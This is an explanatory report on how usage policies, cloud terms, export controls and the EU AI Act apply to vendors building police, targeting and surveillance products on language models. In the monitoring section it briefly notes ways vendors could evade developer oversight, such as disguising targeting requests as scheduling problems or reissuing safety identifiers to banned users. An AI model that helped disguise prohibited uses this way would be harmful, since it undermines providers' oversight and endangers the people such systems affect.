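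| Targeting contractor | Needs approval, with extra scrutiny | Prohibited, unless a tailored government contract allows it |
| Firm using another company's open-weight model | Not covered, unless it also uses OpenAI's services | Not covered, unless it also uses Anthropic's services |

The router's position is the simplest if its customers are ordinary software companies. A router for government users, such as Ask Sage, may need two approvals from OpenAI, one because it passes on direct access and another because its customers use the models for national security. Approval to pass on access does not by itself permit everything the router's customers might do with the models.

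#### The police product

The second vendor sells software for writing police reports. An officer uploads body camera audio, GPT drafts an account of the arrest, and the officer corrects and signs it. The intermediary rule does not apply because the officer is using a feature of the vendor's product and cannot send GPT other prompts. But the vendor still needs OpenAI's approval because the product's purpose is law enforcement, a requirement the vendor could easily miss if it read only the section on intermediaries.

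An approved vendor would still have other obligations. A police report can affect someone's liberty, so a person has to review it. In its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which also cover law enforcement, OpenAI rules out using AI to fabricate evidence or to determine automatically that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. The company also intends to consider whether human reviewers can exercise real judgment, since they may defer to a system's output or have no time to check it.

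An officer who signs a well-written draft at the end of a long shift could easily do both. The vendor might have to change its product to make checking easier, such as by marking each sentence that the recording does not clearly support. If it later added video, it would also have to follow OpenAI's service terms, which forbid using its models to interpret images to help identify a person.

Anthropic, by contrast, forbids using Claude to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, including whether to investigate, arrest or charge someone. Software that only puts an officer's account into clear English seems to comply, but it would not if the draft concluded that the officer had grounds for the arrest or recommended a charge. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a prosecutor may rely largely on the report when deciding whether to charge someone.

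Anthropic's policy prohibits certain police work even if a human reviews it. The policy explicitly keeps law enforcement decisions out of the high-risk category in which human review is enough. It makes an exception for legal research and analysis by police forces and courts. Anthropic excludes no industry as such, so a police department could still use Claude to prepare its budget.

#### The targeting contractor

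The third vendor's software ranks possible targets for a military commander, which is similar to part of what Smack's Omega does. OpenAI's policy bans using its services to develop, procure or use weapons, but the company can grant a named partner an exception after considering the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's promises to comply.

OpenAI's principles do not rule out targeting. OpenAI promises "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate much of the process, and reviewers are supposed to consider how close the software comes to the use of force and whether people can manage the software effectively. People must make informed decisions about the kind of target, the area, the length of the operation and other limits, but they do not have to approve every action. A system that a commander had authorized to attack only armored vehicles, in one valley and for two hours, might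 therefore qualify even without a person approving each shot. This may seem surprisingly permissive given OpenAI's public promise of human responsibility for the use of force.

The contractor would have trouble predicting OpenAI's answer. OpenAI compares its decisions to a growing body of case law, in which earlier rulings clarify the principles. But it commits to sharing these precedents only within the company, so an applicant cannot count on reading them. Publishing short, anonymous summaries would help honest applicants without revealing much about military operations.

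The contractor also could not rely on the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's exceptions apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, so a contractor with its own OpenAI account would presumably need its own approval.

Anthropic bans using Claude to develop or operate targeting software or to manage battlefields. Its public policy describes no way for a contractor to apply for an exception. Anthropic may sign contracts with certain government customers that adapt the restrictions to their mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. One such contract set the military terms for Claude Gov.

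A private contractor is not a government customer, so it would probably have to work under an agency's contract to use Anthropic's models. It can't do this for Pentagon work while the department's ban on Anthropic lasts. The contractor could instead apply to OpenAI or, like the fourth vendor, download a model.

### What open-weight licenses require

A vendor that downloads a model has to follow the model's license, and most of the open-weight models in the earlier cases have very permissive licenses.

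| License | Examples | Main conditions for a vendor | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5.3, DeepSeek R1 | Keep the copyright and license notices | None |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss-20b, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-8B | Keep the notices and mark changed files | None in the license |
| Llama 3.1 Community License | Meta's Llama 3.1 | Display "Built with Llama"; the largest companies need separate permission | Bans many harmful uses, including military ones |

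The police vendor and the targeting contractor could build on any model in the first two rows without asking its maker. OpenAI's brief usage policy for gpt-oss only requires users to obey the law. A contractor can therefore put this free model into targeting software without OpenAI's approval, but would need approval to run the same software on a hosted GPT model. The difference makes some sense because the hosted models are much more capable. It also reflects how little OpenAI could do to enforce a stricter rule on a model whose use it cannot monitor or stop.

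Meta's license for Llama was stricter and prohibited military use, but in November 2024 the company announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use the models. Meta, like OpenAI, granted exceptions to chosen partners. If a vendor breaks the license, Meta can terminate it and demand that the vendor delete its copies, but Meta would first have to discover the breach and might then have to go to court.

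OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* recommends open-weight models to institutions that can neither send their data abroad nor use another company's cloud. A police force might choose such a model for that reason alone.

OpenAI's policy can still affect a vendor with an open-weight model in one way. It forbids customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train a model meant as a substitute for OpenAI's own. A vendor may not copy GPT's answers into the training data for such a model, or use GPT to design training tasks, score the model's attempts or decide which examples to keep. The ban also applies when the vendor does this work for somebody else.

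Suppose the police vendor starts with Qwen3-8B and wants it to write better reports. The vendor may compare the model with GPT, because OpenAI allows evaluation and benchmarking. Using GPT's scores to train the model would probably break the rule, since the finished model would replace a service the vendor could have bought from OpenAI. The vendor might argue that a small model for police reports is no substitute for GPT, and the policy doesn't specify how similar two models must be for the rule to apply. OpenAI's earlier business terms explicitly let customers use outputs to train models that mainly sorted data, as long as the customers did not distribute or sell those models.

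OpenAI says it restricts training on its outputs because such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. This risk is real, but the rule also protects OpenAI from cheaper competitors. A vendor could add excellent safeguards to its model and still break the rule.

### What a developer can see behind a vendor

OpenAI said in November that it monitors its models across most external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the company's systems can analyze information without showing it to staff, then discard it and keep only narrow signals about any abuse. Customers with confidential work will welcome this, but it may make later investigations harder, because a signal of abuse reveals less than the request itself.

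Some violations are easy to recognize. An AI developer can identify the police product fairly quickly from a stream of body-camera transcripts, whether or not its maker applied for approval. The targeting contractor could hide its purpose better, for example by asking GPT to match a list of vehicles with a list of locations as quickly as possible, which would look much like a delivery company's scheduling problem.

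Huxiu describes a safety identifier that a vendor can attach to each end user's requests when many people share an account. OpenAI can then tell the users apart during an investigation without learning their names, and block one person instead of everyone. This is a good design for honest vendors, but a dishonest one could give a banned user a new identifier.

Prior approval makes monitoring easier, because the developer knows what to expect. If OpenAI has approved a product for writing police reports and the product starts sending requests to track people's movements, OpenAI has an obvious reason to ask questions. It cannot make this comparison for a vendor that never described its product.

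### Suspension and documented cutoffs

A developer's main penalty is to withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users and to slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI's earlier business terms allowed it to suspend a customer or an individual end user to prevent a credible risk of harm, or for repeated or serious violations of its policies. OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Users can appeal OpenAI's decisions.

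Suspension can hurt a vendor more than a fine. If OpenAI closed the police vendor's account, the software would stop drafting reports for every department that used it, including those that had followed the rules. That risk should make vendors careful, but it may also make developers reluctant to act against a large vendor over one customer's behavior. This is another reason to use identifiers that let developers block a single user.

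Few cutoffs are known, and outsiders prompted some of them. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended Delphi, a startup that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, after The Washington Post reported on the political group behind the chatbot. In November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, which made a talking teddy bear, after the consumer group U.S. PIRG found that the bear discussed sexual topics and told children where to find dangerous objects. Both products were ordinary applications, which the new intermediary rule would exempt.

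OpenAI said it had found another case itself. In early 2025 it cut off an engineer whose videos showed a motorized rifle that obeyed spoken commands through its service. The videos were popular online, so they were easy to find. Developers have little reason to publicize most suspensions, and three cases are too few to establish how many violations they catch.

Contracts also require one side to compensate the other in some cases, mainly to protect the developer. Under OpenAI's earlier business terms, a customer had to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sued OpenAI over the customer's application. The terms generally capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, but the cap did not apply to this duty. A vendor that had spent $10,000 on GPT could therefore owe far more than that if its product led somebody to sue OpenAI.

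### Why an injured person may have no claim

Suppose the police software falsely reports that the driver held a knife, the officer signs the report without noticing, and the driver spends a week in jail. The vendor may have broken its promise to OpenAI that a person would properly review high-stakes work, but the driver is not a party to their contract.

American courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended it to benefit that person. The driver's lawyer could point to the section of OpenAI's policy called "Protect people". The vendor would answer that the policy sets conditions for using a service and gives the public no rights. The duty to cover legal costs does not help the driver either, because the money goes to OpenAI.

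A tenant rejected by an AI system built on Claude might have a slightly better argument, because Anthropic writes that its high-risk requirements "are meant to protect individuals". That statement could help show whom the requirements were supposed to benefit, although a court might still find that neither company meant to let tenants sue. The driver could not use that statement even if the police software ran on Claude, because Anthropic bans law enforcement decisions outright instead of covering them in its high-risk requirements.

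The driver may still be able to sue the police department or the vendor on other grounds, such as negligence or a civil rights violation. The usage policy could then serve as evidence. If OpenAI required a meaningful human check and the vendor designed its software so that officers could sign a draft without reading it, the driver's lawyer could use the requirement as a good example of what a more careful company would have done.

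## Cloud providers' terms and Microsoft's cutoff of an Israeli military unit

Cloud providers have their own rules and can also cut off customers. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Seven weeks earlier, journalists had reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

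### The recordings in the Netherlands

The surveillance reports came from an investigation by the Guardian and two other news organizations into Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* describes how the unit stored recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

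Azure let Unit 8200 store the calls of millions of people, whether or not it suspected them of anything, while the unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, or roughly 200 million hours of audio, though the documents did not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's archive had helped officers plan airstrikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Several sources said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

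Storing recordings doesn't require a language model, so no model's refusals could have prevented it. Only the cloud provider's rules stood in the way.

Microsoft told the reporters that it had not known about the surveillance and that it worked with the unit on cybersecurity. One intelligence source thought executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily have guessed, since the unit had told them it needed more space for audio files. After publication, the military said Microsoft was not helping it store or process data, but Microsoft's own findings soon made that hard to believe.

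### What Microsoft examined

In May 2025, before it cut off the unit, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in government clouds supported by other providers.

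After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and that nobody had opened the ministry's files. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers.

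Those promises are reasonable, because a hospital or law firm would be unwise to use Azure if Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever somebody made an accusation. But when Microsoft doesn't read the files, a review that finds no wrongdoing is weak evidence that the customer behaved well. The Decoder noted that Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 without examining the contents of the military's data.

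Microsoft said that its standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but its public statements did not quote the clause. Its general acceptable use policy for online services bars customers from breaking the law or using a service "to violate the rights of others". A separate code for AI services has more specific rules on surveillance, but it would not obviously apply to plain storage. Microsoft also avoided saying outright that the ministry had broken the terms. It described the cutoff as a way to ensure compliance and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had been allowed.

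### After the cutoff

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions and kept the ministry as a customer for other services, including cybersecurity. According to a Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 seemed to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August investigation, so they were probably gone before the cutoff. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the military responded to the newspaper's questions.

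In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich had left as head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary after an internal investigation. Headquarters suspected that the subsidiary had not been open about how the defense ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several other managers left, and Microsoft France took over supervision of the office.

Globes reported estimates that, by then, Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. Microsoft was left mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. Before the war, Microsoft had expected its partnership with Unit 8200 alone to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, so the lost business may be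 substantial.

In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews as the work changes, and a new way for employees to report concerns anonymously. Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* that the company will also change how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. This could matter more than the other measures because an engineer with such a clearance may know what a project is for but be forbidden to tell managers in another country.

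In a joint letter that May, EFF, Amnesty International and other rights groups had called on Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. But the June summary does not identify the disabled services or explain how the ministry had used them.

Microsoft's decision also raises the question of who should control a government's surveillance. Lawfare describes cloud companies as holding "kill switches" over state programs. The Pentagon made a similar complaint about Anthropic, and that complaint has some merit here too, since nobody elected Microsoft's managers. But Microsoft only declined to store the calls itself, and the unit apparently found another place for them.

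### Two sets of rules on one platform

The ministry's storage was subject only to Microsoft's terms. A customer that uses another company's model through a cloud platform may have to follow both the cloud provider's acceptable use policy and the model developer's usage policy, which the provider passes on.

Databricks, which sells a cloud platform for data analysis and AI, publishes OpenAI's usage policy for customers who use OpenAI's models there. These customers pay Databricks and may never sign anything with OpenAI, but they still have to follow OpenAI's rules. A third company's rules may also apply, because Databricks runs on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. For instance, Microsoft's acceptable use policy covers people who reach its services through one of its customers.

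When a cloud provider's rules differ from the model developer's, the customer has to follow the stricter ones. OpenAI has no general ban on sexual content, but Microsoft applied its own AI code to the OpenAI models it hosted. The 2025 version of that code prohibits sexually explicit material and chatbots used for erotic or romantic purposes, so a startup with a companion app that OpenAI would accept could be unable to buy the same model from Microsoft. Amazon cannot waive Anthropic's rules for a customer that wants to use Claude, even if Amazon's own rules allow the use.

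Enforcement depends partly on who runs the model. If the cloud provider runs it, the provider may be the only company able to see misuse, and the developer has to rely on the provider. With Claude Gov, Anthropic had rules for the military but could not see any prompts.

### Surveillance, weapons and police work

The three largest American cloud providers write their restrictions quite differently. The table uses rules published in 2024 and 2025, which the companies can revise.

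| Provider | Surveillance | Weapons | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI services | No unlawful surveillance, and no persistent tracking of a person without consent | No specific ban, but no use that can harm people | No facial recognition for US state or local police, or on mobile cameras in real time for any police |
| Amazon's AI services | No unlawful tracking, monitoring or identification | No lethal function without human authorization or control | No use of its face-comparison service in criminal investigations, except to find missing people |
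| Google's cloud and generative AI services | No tracking or monitoring of people without consent | No specific ban, but no use that leads to injury or death | No specific ban, but human supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights in high-risk areas |

Microsoft's ban on any use that "can inflict harm" would rule out much military work if read literally, yet the company sells to defense ministries. The rule is so broad that, in practice, Microsoft decides which harms count. Amazon's rule on weapons is narrower and more predictable. A targeting contractor could apparently comply by having an officer authorize each strike.

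The imaginary police vendor described earlier could probably run its report-writing software on any of these clouds. It would break Microsoft's rules if it added a tool that matched faces in body camera footage for a city police department. That ban applies only to state and local police, so it would not cover the FBI, but the worldwide ban on real-time facial recognition with mobile cameras would.

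The provider normally decides whether a customer has broken these rules. Microsoft may withdraw access to its AI services "at Microsoft's sole discretion". A version of its general cloud agreement lets it suspend a service while a violation continues, with advance notice when reasonable. Amazon also used this kind of power in 2021, when it shut down accounts linked to the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group after Amnesty International reported that NSO had used Amazon's services.

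#### A contract that forbids cutoffs

A large enough customer can get a provider to give up this power. In 2021, Israel awarded Google and Amazon Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that covers the country's government and military. The Intercept (2024) found that an "adjusted" policy drafted by Google and the Israeli government governs the project instead of Google's general terms.

Google and Amazon are barred from suspending Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service, according to leaked documents described in a Guardian article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Israeli officials feared that employees or shareholders would press the companies to withdraw. The Wire adds that the ban applies even if the companies change their policies. Google and Amazon deny evading any legal obligations, but that denial does not address whether they gave up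 the right to enforce their own rules.

If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon under this contract, it chose a provider that had promised not to cut off service the way Microsoft later did. Amazon's published rules on surveillance would then be little help in predicting what would happen if journalists found the recordings there.

#### Regulators and people outside the contract

The Palestinians whose calls Microsoft stored had no contract with the company, so they, like the driver in the false police report, would struggle to enforce its terms. But European data protection law gives people rights over their personal data without a contract, and regulators can demand information that a company is reluctant to examine.

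The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data regulator about the stored calls, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In December 2026, two other groups asked the Dutch regulator to investigate a separate service. They allege that Microsoft's Dutch servers support an app Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit relatives, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. The groups cite internal records from a whistleblower, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed.

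Server location seems to have mattered a lot to both Microsoft and Israel. IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* argues that the legal risk in Europe alarmed Microsoft. According to +972 Magazine, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that European laws could lead to orders restricting the cloud services it used. Amazon and Google agreed under Nimbus to build data centers in Israel, partly to keep the government's data away from foreign regulators.

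### Renting computers for an open-weight model

A vendor can avoid the second set of rules by renting computers and installing an open-weight model. The model's developer is not a party to the rental contract, and a license like the one for GLM-5.3 puts no limits on use. The vendor then has to follow only the host's terms and the law.

The host's terms for rented computers may also be looser than those for its own AI services. Microsoft's AI code applies to services it defines as Microsoft AI services, which probably do not include software that a customer installs on a rented machine. The companion startup that could not buy GPT from Microsoft might therefore be able to run a downloaded model on Microsoft's computers and follow only the general acceptable use policy.

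The startup would also escape some useful duties. The AI code requires customers to test their applications, put strong controls on inputs and outputs, and authenticate users. Abliteration either omits very similar precautions or leaves them to its customers.

The general policy still prohibits attempts to break into other people's systems. In one product agreement, Microsoft makes customers responsible for their end users and tells them to ensure those users follow the policy. If the same duty applied to a vendor of unrestricted models and a criminal used the vendor's service to attack a company, Microsoft would have grounds to suspend the vendor. Merely offering a model that would write attack code is less clearly a violation, because such code has lawful uses.

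A host could tighten its terms fairly quickly. For services billed by use, the same version of Microsoft's cloud agreement applies the terms in force at the start of each billing period. SAMexpert (2026), a licensing consultancy, found that a June 2026 revision added three prohibitions to every Microsoft online service, although Microsoft described the change as an update "for clarity". If Microsoft banned unrestricted models, vendors that paid by use might have only until their next billing period to comply.

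#### Has a host removed such a vendor?

There seems to be no public case of a major cloud provider removing a vendor for selling an unrestricted language model. The nearest example involves Civitai, an image-generation site that relied on open-weight models. The cloud company OctoML dropped Civitai in December 2023, after 404 Media reported that OctoML's staff thought some images made through the site could count as child pornography. Civitai stayed in business.

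Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021. It objected to violent posts that Parler had not taken down, and the network was offline for about five weeks. A small AI vendor cut off for that long might lose most of its customers, especially if they could switch to a competitor in minutes.

The lack of a comparable case for language models is only weak evidence that hosts tolerate these vendors. Hosts, like developers, have little reason to publicize removals, and Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3 is only a few months old. Hosts may also not know what the vendors are selling.

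### What a host cannot see or stop

A host knows how many computers a vendor rents and how much data passes through them, but a model that writes recipes may produce the same bill as one that writes malware. Microsoft had an easier case with Unit 8200, because a foreign military's storage of thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands was easy to see in Microsoft's business records. A vendor of unrestricted models may advertise openly, as Abliteration does, but the host would not learn from the advertising how customers use the models.

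Isolated government clouds make monitoring even harder. A provider may supply and maintain the computers without seeing the work done on them, or may rely on employees who cannot discuss that work. OpenAI's cloud-only rule for the Pentagon does not by itself show what officers use the models for.

A model vendor can also change hosts more easily than the owner of an intelligence archive can. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a copy of GLM-5.3 would be about 160 gigabytes. The Israeli military's data in the Netherlands was about 70,000 times larger. Finding enough suitable processors and reconnecting customers would be harder for the vendor than moving the model.

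A customer can also buy its own equipment. One source told +972 Magazine that servers and processors would have cost Unit 8200 much less than moving its data to Azure, though other sources said the archive was too large for military servers alone. EdgeRunner's customers run their models on laptops, so no cloud provider can interrupt them. A vendor with its own data center is nearly as independent, though it still has to buy chips.

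## Export controls and the EU AI Act

US export controls restrict the chips a vendor buys far more than the models it runs. As of December 2026, no general US rule requires a license to send an AI model abroad. A vendor that makes only small changes to a downloaded model also avoids the duties that the EU AI Act places on model makers. These laws affect vendors mainly when they sell to a foreign military or when their products help make serious decisions about people in Europe.

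### What US export law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the Export Administration Regulations, the general rules on what may leave the United States. They cover goods, software and technology (information needed to develop, produce or use an item). Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

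An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Brazilian engineer on a temporary visa, that counts as an export to Brazil under US export rules.

The U.S. government can also restrict help Americans give foreigners. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, notes that the export control law covers "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons". An American engineer who adapted a free Chinese model for Russian military intelligence could break the law, even though Russia could have downloaded the same model.

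### The rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted chip exports and required licenses to export the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule did not cover any open-weight models or any closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The rule also covered model weights produced abroad in data centers with advanced American chips, including versions later fine-tuned or compressed, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the text. BIS warned cloud providers that they could be aiding a violation if they helped a foreign company train such a model and the company exported it without a license.

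Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress.

The Commerce Department formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The repeal removed the entry for model weights from the list of controlled items, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

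Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million on the government's measure of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The public can comment until January 19, so the details may change.

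This rule will affect most vendors only indirectly. If it works, Chinese developers such as Z.ai will find it harder to rent chips for training, and vendors may have fewer or weaker new models to download. The rule doesn't affect copies of models already in circulation. It also doesn't stop someone in Beijing from asking a hosted model a question, because that uses a tiny fraction of the threshold.

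### Why published weights are exempt

The export regulations do not apply to software that its maker has published for anyone to obtain and share. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. The exclusion is also practical, because a license requirement cannot keep a file from someone who can download it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of chips is an obvious candidate.

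Under the 2025 rule, a US developer would have needed a license to send a powerful model's weights to a single bank in Dubai. The exemption would have let it avoid this requirement by publishing the weights for anyone to download, but developers had strong commercial reasons not to do that.

The exemption covers only published material, so a vendor that fine-tunes a free model and keeps its own version private can't rely on it.

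### Is using a hosted model an export?

For years, the Commerce Department held that letting foreigners use software over a network was not an export if they received no technology or source code. It reached this conclusion in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that companies have widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the department's website in June.

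That month Commerce took the opposite position on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter dated June 12, a notice that a single company needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The letter required a license before any foreigner could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

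Commerce based the worldwide ban partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. This made the ban hard to justify, because a Canadian accountant using Fable 5, for example, had no evident connection to Chinese or Russian intelligence.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Commerce had the power to control access at all. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called Commerce's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review was more skeptical. A Fable user receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code, so it is a stretch to claim that Anthropic has released the model to that user.

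Commerce could reply that a customer can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs. Experts can sometimes do this, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export. Copying a model from its answers is similarly laborious, so the possibility seems a weak reason to treat every answer as an export.

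Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This seems a better basis for a future rule, because instructions for building a missile part are equally useful whether they come from a model or a manual. However, it would justify controls on particular answers, whereas the letter covered the two models as a whole.

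An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a week later that the government had lifted the controls, so a court may never decide the question. The Commerce Department could use the same method again, so an integrator that depends on a single hosted model should have a replacement ready, even if all its customers are American.

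Congress could settle part of the dispute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' access to items over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The bill does not seem to have become law, and it will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

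Commerce did not need the bill for its November rule, because that rule controls shipping chips to a data center, which is plainly an export. Models are different, and even if the bill passed, Commerce would first have to decide which ones to control, now that it has removed model weights from its list.

| Activity | Does a US firm need an export license from Commerce in December 2026? |
|---|---|
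| Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download | Generally no |
| Sending an ordinary business model's private weights to an ally | Usually no |
| Letting a foreigner use a hosted model | Usually no, unless Commerce has sent the developer a letter |
| Supplying advanced chips to a data center that provides a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Yes |
| Adapting a model for Chinese or Russian military intelligence | Yes, even if the original model was free |

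US sanctions are separate and can prohibit a sale even when Commerce requires no license.

### Selling a military model to an ally

Military products may fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a stricter set of rules that the State Department enforces. These rules cover the weapons and other items on the US Munitions List, technical data about those items, and defense services, such as helping a foreign army use the items.

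A US startup that downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on military data and offers it to the Polish army may need an export license, depending largely on the training data and the model's purpose. The startup needed no license to download the original model, but its fine-tuned version is a new, unpublished product. EdgeRunner AI could face this situation if it sold its laptop models abroad.

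| What the startup provides | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A model trained on public Army manuals to draft memos and answer questions about doctrine | Probably ordinary software, with no license needed for Poland |
| A model trained on restricted repair manuals for a missile launcher | The weights may count as technical data, which would require a State Department license |
| A model built to match weapons to targets | The software may itself be a defense item and require a license |
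| Engineers who help the Polish army connect the model to its weapons | A defense service, which usually requires the State Department's approval |

The hardest question is whether training a model on the repair manuals makes its weights technical data. The model may be able to repeat the manuals' contents even though it does not store them as files. If a Polish mechanic can ask it how to repair the launcher and get the restricted procedure, sending the model has much the same effect as sending the manual. The State Department does not seem to have published a ruling on when this makes a model's weights technical data. The startup could ask the department to decide before signing a contract. It could also train the export version only on public documents, though that would probably make the model less useful.

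Hosting the model in the United States would not solve the problem, because each answer containing technical data could be an export of that data. Rozenshtein's theory about individual answers fits better here than in Anthropic's case, because the arms rules already control the information in the manual and the model would be another way of delivering it.

A defense service can require approval even if the engineers use only public information. The startup might be free to send Poland a harmless model but need approval to send a team to show officers how to plan strikes with it. A small company could easily miss this rule because setting up the software is an ordinary part of many sales.

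The startup would have an easier time selling to Britain or Australia than to Poland. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many American defense items and services without a license, but Poland has no such arrangement.

These controls protect US military information and let the government choose who receives American military help. They do not test whether a model gives reliable answers or refuses to help plan an unlawful attack. The State Department could attach conditions to a license, but granting the license would not certify that the model is safe.

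### The EU's exclusion for military AI

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to its use. It does not apply to systems that a company sells or a customer uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private vendors as well as governments, so the Act would not cover the Polish army's new assistant. Other laws, including the law of armed conflict, would still apply.

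The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the startup also sold the assistant to the Polish police, that version would have to comply with the Act. If the army lent its copy to the police, whoever put it to civilian use would be responsible for compliance. The Act can also apply to an American vendor that stays in the United States if people in the EU use its system's output.

### What vendors of high-risk systems must do

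The Act's strictest rules for permitted products apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that screens job applicants, judges whether people can repay a loan, or evaluates the reliability of evidence for the police. Software that turned a Polish police officer's recorded account of an arrest into a written report would not clearly match any use on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It would probably match the one on evidence if the vendor added a score for how believable each witness was.

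The company that offers such a system under its own name must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical documents and design it so that people can oversee it. The company must also assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and report serious incidents afterwards. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum is lower for small companies.

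Most of these duties fall on the integrator. If a company in Dublin uses GPT to build software that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider of the high-risk system, even though OpenAI made the model. It would still be the provider if it used an open-weight model, and complying might be harder, because developers who release models under free licenses are often exempt from a duty to document them for integrators.

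The Act also gives some rights to people outside the contract. A rejected job applicant could complain to a regulator and, once the relevant rules apply, ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. The driver in the earlier example, who was jailed because of a false police report, had no comparable right under OpenAI's usage policy.

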